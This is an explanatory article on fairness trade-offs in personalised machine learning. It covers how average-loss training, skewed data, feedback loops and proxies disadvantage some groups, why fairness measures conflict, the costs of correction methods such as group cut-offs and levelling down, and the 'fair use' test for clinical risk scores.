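# Fairness trade-offs in personalised machine learning and methods for reducing bias

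## How personalised systems learn from users and how some people lose out

Personalised machine learning fits a computer system's output to the person it serves. A film service orders its catalogue differently for each subscriber, a hospital's risk calculator takes a patient's sex and age into account, and a chatbot may keep a note that its user is vegetarian. Each of these systems uses a model, a mathematical function whose settings (parameters) a computer has adjusted to fit past examples. A personalised model's output depends on data about the particular user or the user's group. A generic model is the same kind of model trained without that personal data. Researchers use the generic model as the baseline, so personalisation has helped someone if that person does better with the personalised model than with the generic one.

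Much of the research on who loses out from personalised systems concerns protected attributes, traits such as sex, race, age or disability that law or ethics restricts as grounds for unequal treatment. But the people a system serves badly do not always share such a trait. For example, a viewer with unusual taste in films can get poor recommendations whatever her age or race.

### Four forms of personalisation

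The simplest form of personalisation adds personal attributes to a predictor. A clinical risk score estimates the probability of disease from test results, and its designers can include sex, age or race as further inputs, each with its own weight. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, report that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity.

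Recommender systems, which help people find films, products or jobs, mostly infer taste from behaviour. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a classic method called matrix factorisation. Training gives every user and every item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, and the system predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two entries, one for romance and one for horror. A viewer at (0.9, −0.2) and a film at (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, and the service would rank that film above any with a lower score. In practice, the entries are learned from the records of many users, so the films one person gets depend on what people with similar histories watched. Nobody chooses or names what the entries represent. Current systems compute the lists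 with neural networks but keep the same structure. The ranking also affects sellers and artists, so Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, separates fairness to users, who want good recommendations, from fairness to items, which need exposure.

Developers also tune language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, on human preferences. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. When they pool the judgements of many raters, the model is only loosely personalised, since it suits raters in general. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also covers methods that learn each user's preferences separately.

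Finally, a developer can leave the model's parameters unchanged and supply information about the user with each request, such as a profile, earlier conversations or files. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted memory that persists between sessions, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). The mechanism can be simple. One prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains the 20 stored memories most similar to the user's request and an instruction to use any that help. A prompt in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalisation affects people over time, supplied a summary of past conversations and told the model not to say that it had one. A user in that position can't easily tell that someone else would have got a different answer.

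### Training on average error

Most of these models learn by the same recipe. A computer compares the model's outputs with the right answers in the training examples, works out an error for each (the loss), and adjusts the parameters to make the average loss as small as possible. Every example counts equally in that average, so a group counts in proportion to its size. With two groups that make up shares α₁ and α₂ of the data, and average errors R₁ and R₂, training minimises

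R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂

In a simple example, a single model serves 100 people, of whom 90 need output A and 10 need output B, and has no information that tells them apart. Giving everyone A is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 90% for B, so training settles on A. The developer reports 90% accuracy, but the system is wrong for all 10 people who need B, even though there was no error in the computation. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the term "representation disparity" for this combination of a low average error and a high error in a small group.

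When the output is a number, the model can choose a value between what two groups need, but that value will be closer to what the majority needs. Suppose 90 users need the value 0, 10 need the value 1, and the loss is the squared distance from what each person needs. The average loss is smallest at an output of 0.1, which is off by 0.1 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, so the squared error is 81 times as large for the minority. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the term aggregation bias for the general problem of applying one model to populations in which the same inputs call for different outputs. Its medical example is HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and gender, so a single model may not be the best one for any group, even if the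 training data contain every group in equal numbers.

Personalisation solves the problem in the toy example, because a model can serve everybody if its data shows who belongs to the group of 10. But it then has to learn what those people need from 10 examples instead of 90, and those examples have to be correct.

### From skewed data to unequal results

"Biased data" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because its training data consists of ratings by people who underrated women.

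Like the smile detector, image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, suffered from too few examples. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and Suresh and Guttag cite work in which a classifier did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from India or Pakistan. Even a perfectly representative sample does not remove the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population still supplies only 5% of the examples. Data on individual items can also be scarce. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings, about 20% of the films have around 65% of the ratings, which leaves less data about the films that viewers with rarer tastes enjoy.

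A group can also be well represented in the data but have poor-quality records. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, over two thirds of them Black. Black participants were more likely not to know whether a relative had had colorectal cancer (7.2%, compared with 4.4% of White participants). A recorded family history was associated with 74% higher odds of developing the cancer within ten years among White participants, but with no increase among Black participants. An empty family-history field is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient, but a model without race as an input must give the field the same weight for everyone.

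Bias can also enter through the label, the answer that the model learns to predict. *Towards Responsible AI in Banking* (Castelnovo, 2024) gives the example of a bank that trains a lending model on its loan officers' past decisions rather than on whether borrowers repaid, so the model learns any prejudice the officers had. The label is often a stand-in for something nobody can observe directly, such as arrest for crime or medical spending for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) discusses a commercial tool that predicted spending to pick patients for extra care. Because Black patients had less access to treatment, their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients, and the tool underestimated their need. A model can therefore choose the wrong people even when it predicts such a label very accurately.

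Feedback loops make these faults grow because the system's choices shape its next training data. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a recommender receives reactions only to what it recommended, so it gets no data on whether users would like an item it never shows. The loop also affects who stays on the platform. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in the other. In each round, a user from the smaller group has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and a user from the larger group has a 50% chance. Users who receive none leave, and each newcomer belongs to a group with a probability equal to that group's current share of users. On those figures, about 297 people leave the smaller group in the first round and about 272 join it, so it falls from 495 to roughly 470. The smaller group keeps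 shrinking in later rounds until the platform settles with the larger group heavily over-represented.

That simulation starts with a small difference in interest between the groups, but Hashimoto and colleagues showed that even this is unnecessary. In one of their examples, half the users need an output of −1 and half need +1. The loss is the squared distance between the output and what the user needs, and a user stays with probability e^(−loss). The best single output is then 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If chance raises the second group's share to 51%, retraining moves the output to 0.02, which lowers that group's loss to 0.96 and raises the first group's to 1.04. About 38.3% of the second group then stay, compared with 35.3% of the first, so the next round of training starts from a more uneven population. The even split is an unstable equilibrium, and the other equilibria are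 outputs that fit one group exactly.

These mathematical models use simple rules about who leaves, and they show that such a spiral can happen, but not how often it does. There is less evidence from people. Hashimoto and colleagues had 1,000 paid online workers type tweets in African-American or Standard American English with an autocomplete system and asked whether they would keep using it. They simulated the rest because a live experiment would have cost too much.

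Averaging over people who disagree does a different kind of harm, which can occur even when every record is accurate. If 70 raters like short answers and 30 like long ones, a single score for each answer puts the short one first for all 100. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, given unlimited comparisons, the usual way of fitting such a score amounts to a Borda count, an election method that ranks candidates by points across all voters, so developers may be using a voting rule they did not choose. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, notes that a user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that three people had each classed as hateful, offensive or neither. Majority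 voting gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict, and the resulting models were overconfident on the contested posts. With only three judgements per post, though, the study could not separate real disagreement from one person's misreading.

The last way people lose out is through proxies, which are permitted pieces of data, such as postcodes, from which a person or model can infer a withheld trait. Where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, a lender that uses applicants' postcodes may treat Black and White applicants differently even if it never asks about race. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training gives weight to any input that reduces average error, and a postcode may do so partly because it carries information about race. A system with more data about a person is likely to hold more proxies. For example, an AI agent that reads a user's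 email can pick up signs of their wealth.

### Exclusion, lower quality and different treatment

People can lose out in different ways, which call for different judgements. One is exclusion, where the system barely works for someone or never reaches them. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two large US health systems and found that the availability and completeness of family history differed by sex, race and ethnicity, and preferred language. Software that searches those records for high-risk families will miss patients whose family history nobody recorded. These omissions are not logged as errors, because the software made no prediction about those patients that could turn out false. New users of a chatbot with memory are excluded in a milder way until they have built up a history.

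Lower quality is easier to measure. A speech recogniser that gets more words wrong for people with a minority accent is still somewhat useful to them, and a developer who reports error rates by group can see the gap. Few people would say these speakers deserve worse recognition, but they may disagree about how much accuracy for others to give up to close the gap.

Different treatment may or may not be wrong. In breathing tests, for example, the same adjustment can help people in one setting and harm them in another. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and doctors compare the reading with the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Average readings in the United States are lower for Black people than for White people, so many reference equations used to lower the expected value for Black patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi recount that in 1978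 the US workplace safety regulator required an adjustment of this kind in the cotton industry, to stop employers from turning Black applicants away over their readings. In a clinic, the same adjustment can make damaged lungs look normal and delay treatment.

Data alone cannot show whether a measured difference between groups is itself unjust. Castelnovo describes two opposed starting points. Under "what you see is what you get", measured differences are real and relevant. Under "we are all equal", they result from biased measurement or, in a variant, from unequal life circumstances. A bank that finds lower average incomes among women applicants will reach different conclusions about its lending model depending on which starting point it adopts.

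Some harms fall on people other than the system's user. Suresh and Guttag, drawing on earlier work, distinguish allocative harm, where people miss out on resources or opportunities, from representational harm, where a system demeans an identity. Their example is a search engine that shows adverts about criminal records more often beside African American names. If a lender sees the adverts and refuses a loan, the harm is allocative, but the stereotype is a representational harm whether or not a lender sees them.

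### Why deleting a protected attribute does not settle the matter

Removing race or sex from the inputs may not solve these problems. The best-known obstacle is that other inputs can act as proxies, and these need not be as obvious as a postcode. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite models that predict a patient's race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, although the images seem to contain no sign of race that a human could see. Removing these inputs also does nothing about aggregation bias, where a model fails a smaller group because it cannot distinguish that group from the larger one.

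Leaving race out of a model can take help away from the group this is meant to protect. Zink and colleagues compared a cancer risk model without race to one that included it and let the weight on family history differ between Black and White participants. The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants. Among the half of the cohort with the highest predicted risk, whom a screening programme might call first, the Black share was 66.1% under the race-blind model and 74.4% with race included. Including race changed who would be called far more than it changed ranking accuracy, which rose only from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Poor records account for only part of the shift, since Black participants also had higher cancer rates for other reasons, including unequal access to care.

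Giving a model more personal data can also make its results worse. Using health records built to resemble those behind the spending tool, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, one on 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other on 128 inputs about current health alone. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have serious needs and enrolled more Black patients. The extra inputs improved the prediction of spending, but spending was the wrong target. The additional attribute helped in the cancer study, where the label was a diagnosis and the flaw was in an input.

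A medical formula that leaves out race still depends on an assumption about race. In 2022 researchers replaced the race-specific lung-function equations with a single reference that gives four racial and ethnic groups equal weight. Using a US health survey, Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the new equation implicitly attributes 62% of the gap between Black and White adults in one standard measure to harmful exposures such as pollution and dangerous work. The equation overcorrects if the true share is lower and undercorrects if it is higher. By May 2026 medical societies had removed race from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean, but two societies had kept it in calculators for chest surgery and for fractures from osteoporosis because removing it would have reduced accuracy most for underserved patients.

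## Fairness measures, correction methods and why they conflict

Whether a correction has made a system fairer depends on the measure, and the common measures can disagree about the same model. Most of them compare groups by counting right and wrong predictions. Suppose a clinic uses a model to choose which patients to offer extra care, and later finds out who needed it. These are invented results for two groups of 100 patients:

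| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed care, flagged by the model (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Needed care, missed (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Did not need care, flagged (false positives) | 10 | 4 |
| Did not need care, not flagged (true negatives) | 40 | 76 |

### Three measures on one table

Demographic parity requires each group to receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. The model offers care to 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails. This measure does not account for who needed the care, so the clinic could meet it by choosing patients at random.

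Equalised odds requires each group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The true positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of people in need whom the model flags, which is 80% in both groups (40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people not in need whom the model flags, which is 20% in group A (10 of 50) and 5% in group B (4 of 80). The model therefore fails equalised odds, but it meets a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates.

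Calibration requires that people with the same risk score turn out positive at the same rate in every group. This model has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. In each group, 80% of the flagged patients needed care. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV, or precision), and because it is equal across the groups, the model has predictive parity. But 20% of the unflagged patients in group A needed care, compared with 5% in group B, so the model is not fully calibrated.

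All three measures compare one group's results with another's, whereas envy-freeness, a test for personalised models, checks whether a group would do better with the output personalised for another group.

The choice of fairness measure depends on which error does the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because a missed case doesn't get one. For detention it suggests equal false positive rates, because a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to a clinical score needs calibration. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023), demographic parity suits decisions such as hiring and lending when past records are probably prejudiced and there is no agreed truth to check predictions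 against.

### Why the measures conflict

The false positive rates in the table differ because the groups' needs differ. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that needs care, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. In a group of N patients, pN need care and the model catches TPR × pN of them. If a share PPV of the flagged patients are true positives, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N patients who do not need care gives

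FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group B. Better training can't avoid this difference, because the equation follows from the definitions. A model that correctly identifies at least some people in need can have the same PPV, TPR and FPR in both groups only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

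*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates and equal PPVs and TPRs, the false positive rate would be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. COMPAS also had a higher TPR for Black defendants, which widens the gap.

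Chouldechova also calculated how the gap in false positive rates affects sentencing under a simple rule that gives every defendant classified as high-risk the longer of two penalties. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the rates are 0.20 and 0.05 and the penalties are 12 months apart, such people in the group with the higher rate would serve 1.8 months more on average.

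*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. Its three conditions are calibration within each group and two forms of balance, which require people in need to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people not in need. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. A calibrated score averages to the group's base rate, p, so if y is the average score of people in need and x that of people not in need, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranging gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must also be the same, unless x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

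Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. The share of a group that a model flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but differ in p, their flagged shares match only when TPR equals FPR, and such a model flags people regardless of need. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that satisfying both measures when base rates differ requires selecting at random. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites earlier work showing that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ.

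How much this conflict matters in practice depends on how much the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models were approximately fair on measures that conflict in theory. These findings are compatible. If the clinic's base rates were 0.22 and 0.20 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, the false positive rates would differ by less than one percentage point, and few people would object.

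### Correction before, during and after training

Reweighting is a common correction applied before training. It gives each example a weight based on its group and label, equal to the number of such examples expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the clinic's data, 70 of 200 patients needed care, or 35%, so group B would have 35 patients in need if need were unrelated to group. It has 20, so each gets a weight of 35/20 = 1.75, while each patient in need in group A gets 35/50 = 0.7. After weighting, the share in need is still 35% overall, but it is now also 35% in each group. If the original difference between the groups was real, training on the weighted data makes the model overestimate need in group B and underestimate it in group A, which reduces its accuracy.

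Other methods at this stage edit the inputs, for instance by removing the part of each input that a protected attribute predicts. This lets an organisation correct data before releasing it, and any kind of model can then learn from the corrected data. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that these methods often offer no strong guarantee about the final model's accuracy.

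Correction during training changes what the computer minimises. A penalty method uses

average loss + λ × gap between groups

where the developer picks the measure for the gap, and a larger λ gives up more accuracy to shrink it. A constraint method instead minimises the average loss subject to gap ≤ r. For equalised odds, the gap is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR, so r = 0 demands exact equality and r = 0.05 tolerates five percentage points. In adversarial debiasing, the penalty comes from a second model that tries to guess each person's protected attribute from the first model's predictions. A max-min objective drops the average altogether and maximises the result of whichever group does worst. All of these move the parameters away from the values that fit the training data best on average, and all need access to the training process, which a company that buys its model from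 a vendor may not have.

A developer can leave a trained model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group. Suppose the clinic has 70 places and wants demographic parity, so it offers 35 to each group instead of 50 and 20. The 15 lowest-scoring flagged patients in group A lose their places to the 15 highest-scoring unflagged patients in group B. If 9 of the patients who lost places needed care and 3 of those who gained them did, the programme reaches 50 people in need instead of 56, and the share of correct decisions falls from 86% to 80%. The price of fairness is the share of some other benefit lost to a fairness requirement. Here it is 6 of the 56 people in need whom the programme used to reach, or about 11%. The loss comes entirely from patients near the cut-off, and there would be no loss if the two sets of 15 were equally likely to need care.

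To use group cut-offs, the clinic must know each patient's group when it makes the decision. If no single pair of cut-offs makes both rates match, equalised odds can also require randomness, such as a coin toss between two cut-offs. In search and recommendation, the equivalent step is re-ranking, which reorders a finished list to meet a rule about who or what appears near the top.

### How the methods compare

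Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data. They found that the simplest method, setting a separate cut-off for each group on the most accurate model, matched or beat every other method they tested at every level of equalised odds. They argue that earlier studies favoured complex methods by comparing cut-offs that achieved exact equality with methods that achieved only approximate equality, and by letting each method start from a different underlying model. To compare the methods on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt took each fairness-trained model and chose the cut-offs that made it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This showed how good its underlying scores were. In theory, group cut-offs are close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible estimates, which is plausible for large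 tables of data. The study did not test images or text.

*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven health datasets, using six types of model and 11 fairness measures. The best method at each stage typically lowered accuracy and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy alone could hide a much greater loss. In one test on heart attack patients, 8% of whom died, a method that edits the training data helped a model pass more of the fairness measures, bringing its total to nine. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 94.6%, but the share of deaths it predicted fell from 96% to 36%.

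The ranking of methods in *FAIR-CARE* is weaker evidence because many of the differences were not statistically significant, six of the seven datasets had fewer than 3,000 records, and the methods mostly ran on default settings. The study also found that correction is sometimes unnecessary. On the most balanced dataset, uncorrected models passed at least 9 of the 11 measures.

Correcting a model that is already nearly fair can make it less fair. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group cut-offs to models in areas including lending, criminal justice and education. The cut-offs reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the groups' selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, and increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the rates had differed by less than 5. All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either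 excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data the model had not trained on, so those failures came from fitting the cut-offs to noise, not from a flaw in the method's principle.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

*FairRF* (2026) expresses the usual view that making a model fairer generally makes its predictions worse. The mathematical argument is that ordinary training seeks the lowest possible loss, and adding a requirement can only raise that minimum or leave it unchanged. Demographic parity lowers accuracy even when the model can identify every patient in need. The clinic has 50 such patients in group A and 20 in group B, so if it makes the same number of offers to each group, at least 30 of its 200 decisions must be wrong. In contrast, a perfect model automatically satisfies equalised odds, so any loss of accuracy from requiring it comes from the model's imperfections.

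The argument also applies only to the model's training data. Cruz and Hardt found that, on new data, some fairness methods were slightly more accurate than ordinary training, possibly because those methods had used more computing time.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) provide the best-known evidence that making a model fairer can reduce accuracy very little, in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes with too few places for everyone who might benefit. Three were projects with governments: mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, safety inspections of rental housing in San José, California, and support for 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. The fourth used public data from a charity that crowdfunds classroom supplies. In each case they set a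 separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall without changing the total number of places, then tested the cut-offs on later data.

Before correction, the chosen models' recall in the jail programme was 40% to 100% higher for White people than for Black people. Using a separate cut-off for each group made recall nearly equal, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings. The tests used historical records rather than live decisions, but training on past data and testing on a later period imitates real use reasonably well.

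Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that little accuracy was lost because the programmes had few places. When a programme can reach only the people at highest risk, there are many true cases just above the cut-off and many just below it, so swapping some for others reduces accuracy only slightly. In the clinic example, by contrast, the patients who lost places were three times as likely to need care as those who gained them. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where a programme has many places or where predictions are much more accurate for one group than for another. They tested only equal recall, so their result doesn't show that demographic parity would reduce accuracy as little.

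Another reply is that accuracy itself may be measured wrongly. Suppose 10 more patients in group B needed care but no doctor recorded it. A model that flags them has made 10 better decisions, but a test against the records counts them as 10 new errors, and measured accuracy in the group falls by 10 points. Cruz and Hardt cite a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues in which fairness methods improved overall performance when the labels contained errors. The spending tool described earlier raises the same problem, since a test against medical costs would penalise a model for flagging patients whose need for care had never led to treatment.

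Without independent evidence that the labels are biased, this reply could excuse any loss of accuracy. Biased labels also distort equalised odds and calibration, which use the same records. Narla cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced data appeared to achieve parity. However, a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants.

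### Levelling down

Equality between groups can also come from making one group worse off. The levelling-down objection, associated with Derek Parfit, holds that reducing inequality is no improvement if it only makes the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the objection to machine learning with an imaginary lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. The developer first reclassifies some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. When further false alarms become unacceptable, a gap in recall remains. The developer can still close it by reclassifying some White patients as low risk, but the system will then miss cancers it would have caught, without helping any Black patient.

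They argue that standard methods do this routinely because developers ask for equality and, subject to that, the highest accuracy. Changing a group's recall reduces accuracy least when it alters the predictions the model is least sure about, and both groups have some of those. Raising one group's recall and lowering the other's therefore loses less accuracy than raising the disadvantaged group's all the way. When they ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, the methods closed the gaps by raising one group and lowering the other. Developers can easily overlook this because reports often give only the gap between groups, not each group's own result.

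Some corrections leave every group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study in which most fairness methods for image recognition lowered average recall in all groups, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found a similar pattern when group cut-offs enforced equalised odds. New cut-offs give a model no new information about the people it predicts worst, so enforcing equality lowers performance for the other groups to a level the model can reach for everyone. The problem extends beyond classifiers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that Meta could meet its fairness targets for adverts by levelling down.

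Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach at least a set level of recall, precision or selection. Lowering the rate for the better-served group doesn't help meet this requirement. They tested the approach on a standard dataset for predicting income, where an ordinary model gave positive predictions to far fewer women than men. The usual demographic parity correction raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. A minimum rate could raise the women's rate to the level that correction reached, or to the men's original rate, without changing any man's prediction. Achieving full equality this way usually reduces overall accuracy more than the usual correction does, because it requires changing predictions the model was more confident about. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related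 rule that still aims for equality but doesn't allow any group to end up worse off than it would be with no fairness requirement.

The objection is strongest for goods such as an accurate diagnosis, which one patient can have without taking it from another. The clinic's 70 places are different because group B can gain places only if group A loses some. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that lowering an advantaged group can be justified when it frees a scarce resource or removes an entrenched privilege, but they think developers seldom check whether either applies. Their own remedy, levelling up, also has a drawback in cancer screening, where it means deliberately accepting more false alarms in the disadvantaged group, and the health service must pay for the extra scans.

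## Clinical risk scores that ask for sex, age or race

Some clinical risk scores use personal attributes. The CHA₂DS₂ score for stroke includes sex, the SAPS II score for death in intensive care includes AIDS, and the Denver HIV Risk Score includes age, gender, race and sexual practices. Developers add these attributes because they expect them to improve predictions or, at worst, make no difference, and patients disclose them hoping for more accurate predictions. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) found in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that these attributes can make predictions worse for some of the people who supply them, even when average accuracy improves.

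### The fair use test

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a minimum standard called fair use. It compares a group's results with those its members would have got by withholding their data or claiming to belong to a different group.

Let g be a group, such as women over 60, and let R(g, g) be the personalised model's error rate for its members when they report their group truthfully. R(g, g′) is their error rate when they report some other group g′, and R(g, 0) is their error rate under the generic model. A personalised model meets the standard if, for every g and g′,

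R(g, 0) − R(g, g) ≥ 0 (rationality)

R(g, g′) − R(g, g) ≥ 0 (envy-freeness)

Suppose the personalised model is wrong for 20% of women over 60 and the generic model is wrong for 22%. Personalisation lowers these women's error rate by two percentage points, so the personalised model satisfies rationality. But it violates envy-freeness if it would be wrong for only 18% of them when they claimed to be men over 60.

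The two conditions give patients a reason to answer honestly. A patient who wants an accurate prediction can report her true group, report a false one, or withhold it and get the generic model's prediction. Rationality means that withholding is no better than telling the truth on average, and envy-freeness means that lying is no better. If either condition fails, some group would do better to lie or stay silent, and Suriyakumar and colleagues regard a model that uses its members' data anyway as coercive. They call the conditions "fair use", after the copyright rule that allows copying without the owner's permission. They do not treat meeting the conditions as consent, since a patient may decide that a small gain in accuracy isn't worth disclosing that she has HIV. The argument also assumes that patients want accuracy, but someone hoping for a transplant may want a high risk score whether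 or not it is correct.

Envy-freeness comes from the economics of fair division. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) brought it to machine learning in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, which asks whether each group would prefer its own treatment to the alternatives, even if gaps remained between groups. In their experiments, this allowed more accurate decisions than parity did. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) notes that a group in Zafar and colleagues' model prefers whichever classifier gives more of its members the desirable outcome, such as a loan. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) proposed rationality and envy-freeness together, assuming that each group wants accurate predictions, and used them to decide which groups should have separate models. Suriyakumar and colleagues turned the two conditions into a check on any personalised model, which requires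 training only one more model, the generic one.

### How one group can lose while the average improves

Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented population of 101 people, in which everyone's health depends on the combination of age and sex:

| Group | People | Have the disease | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | None | 0 | 24 |
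| Young men | 25 | All | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | All | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

The generic model has no information that distinguishes these people, so it gives everyone the same prediction. Since 51 of the 101 are healthy, it predicts "healthy" and makes 50 errors.

The personalised model gives everyone b points, adds a points for young people and w points for women, and predicts disease if the total is above zero. It is right about older men only if b is negative, and right about young men and older women only if a and w are each large enough to outweigh b. But young women get both additions, so their total must also be positive. With b = −1, a = 2 and w = 2, older men score −1, young men and older women score 1, and young women score 3, the highest total, although no young women are ill.

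No choice of points gives correct predictions for all four groups, so training produces a model that misclassifies the smallest group, because that adds the fewest errors. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 affect young women, for whom the generic model was right. These women would get correct predictions if they withheld their age and sex or claimed to be older men, so the model violates both conditions.

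This way of entering attributes, with one effect for each category, is called one-hot encoding and is standard in clinical models. The model in the example could avoid every error if it had a separate effect for each combination of age and sex. Even then, a group can be worse off if some other input, such as a blood test, should have a different weight for that group.

Chance variation in the training data can also make a model less accurate for a small group. In another example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, a training sample contains 125 members of a group, of whom 60 are ill and 65 healthy. The generic model predicts illness for all of them, so predicting "healthy" for the group instead appears to prevent five errors. In the wider population, however, 130 of the group's 250 members are ill, so the change causes ten extra errors.

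### Evidence from patient records

Suriyakumar and colleagues used records of 1,152 patients to predict obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding age and sex to the model reduced the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Error fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose for two of the six groups, from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60.

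Those figures describe the patients used to train the model. To test such models on new patients, Suriyakumar and colleagues held back a fifth of each of six clinical datasets, which covered sleep apnoea, heart disease and deaths in intensive care. With the standard set-up, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) with one-hot encoding, they report a statistically significant violation in error on four of the six, although their results table shows violations on five. In the apnoea data, the worst-affected group's error was 9.6 points higher than under the generic model.

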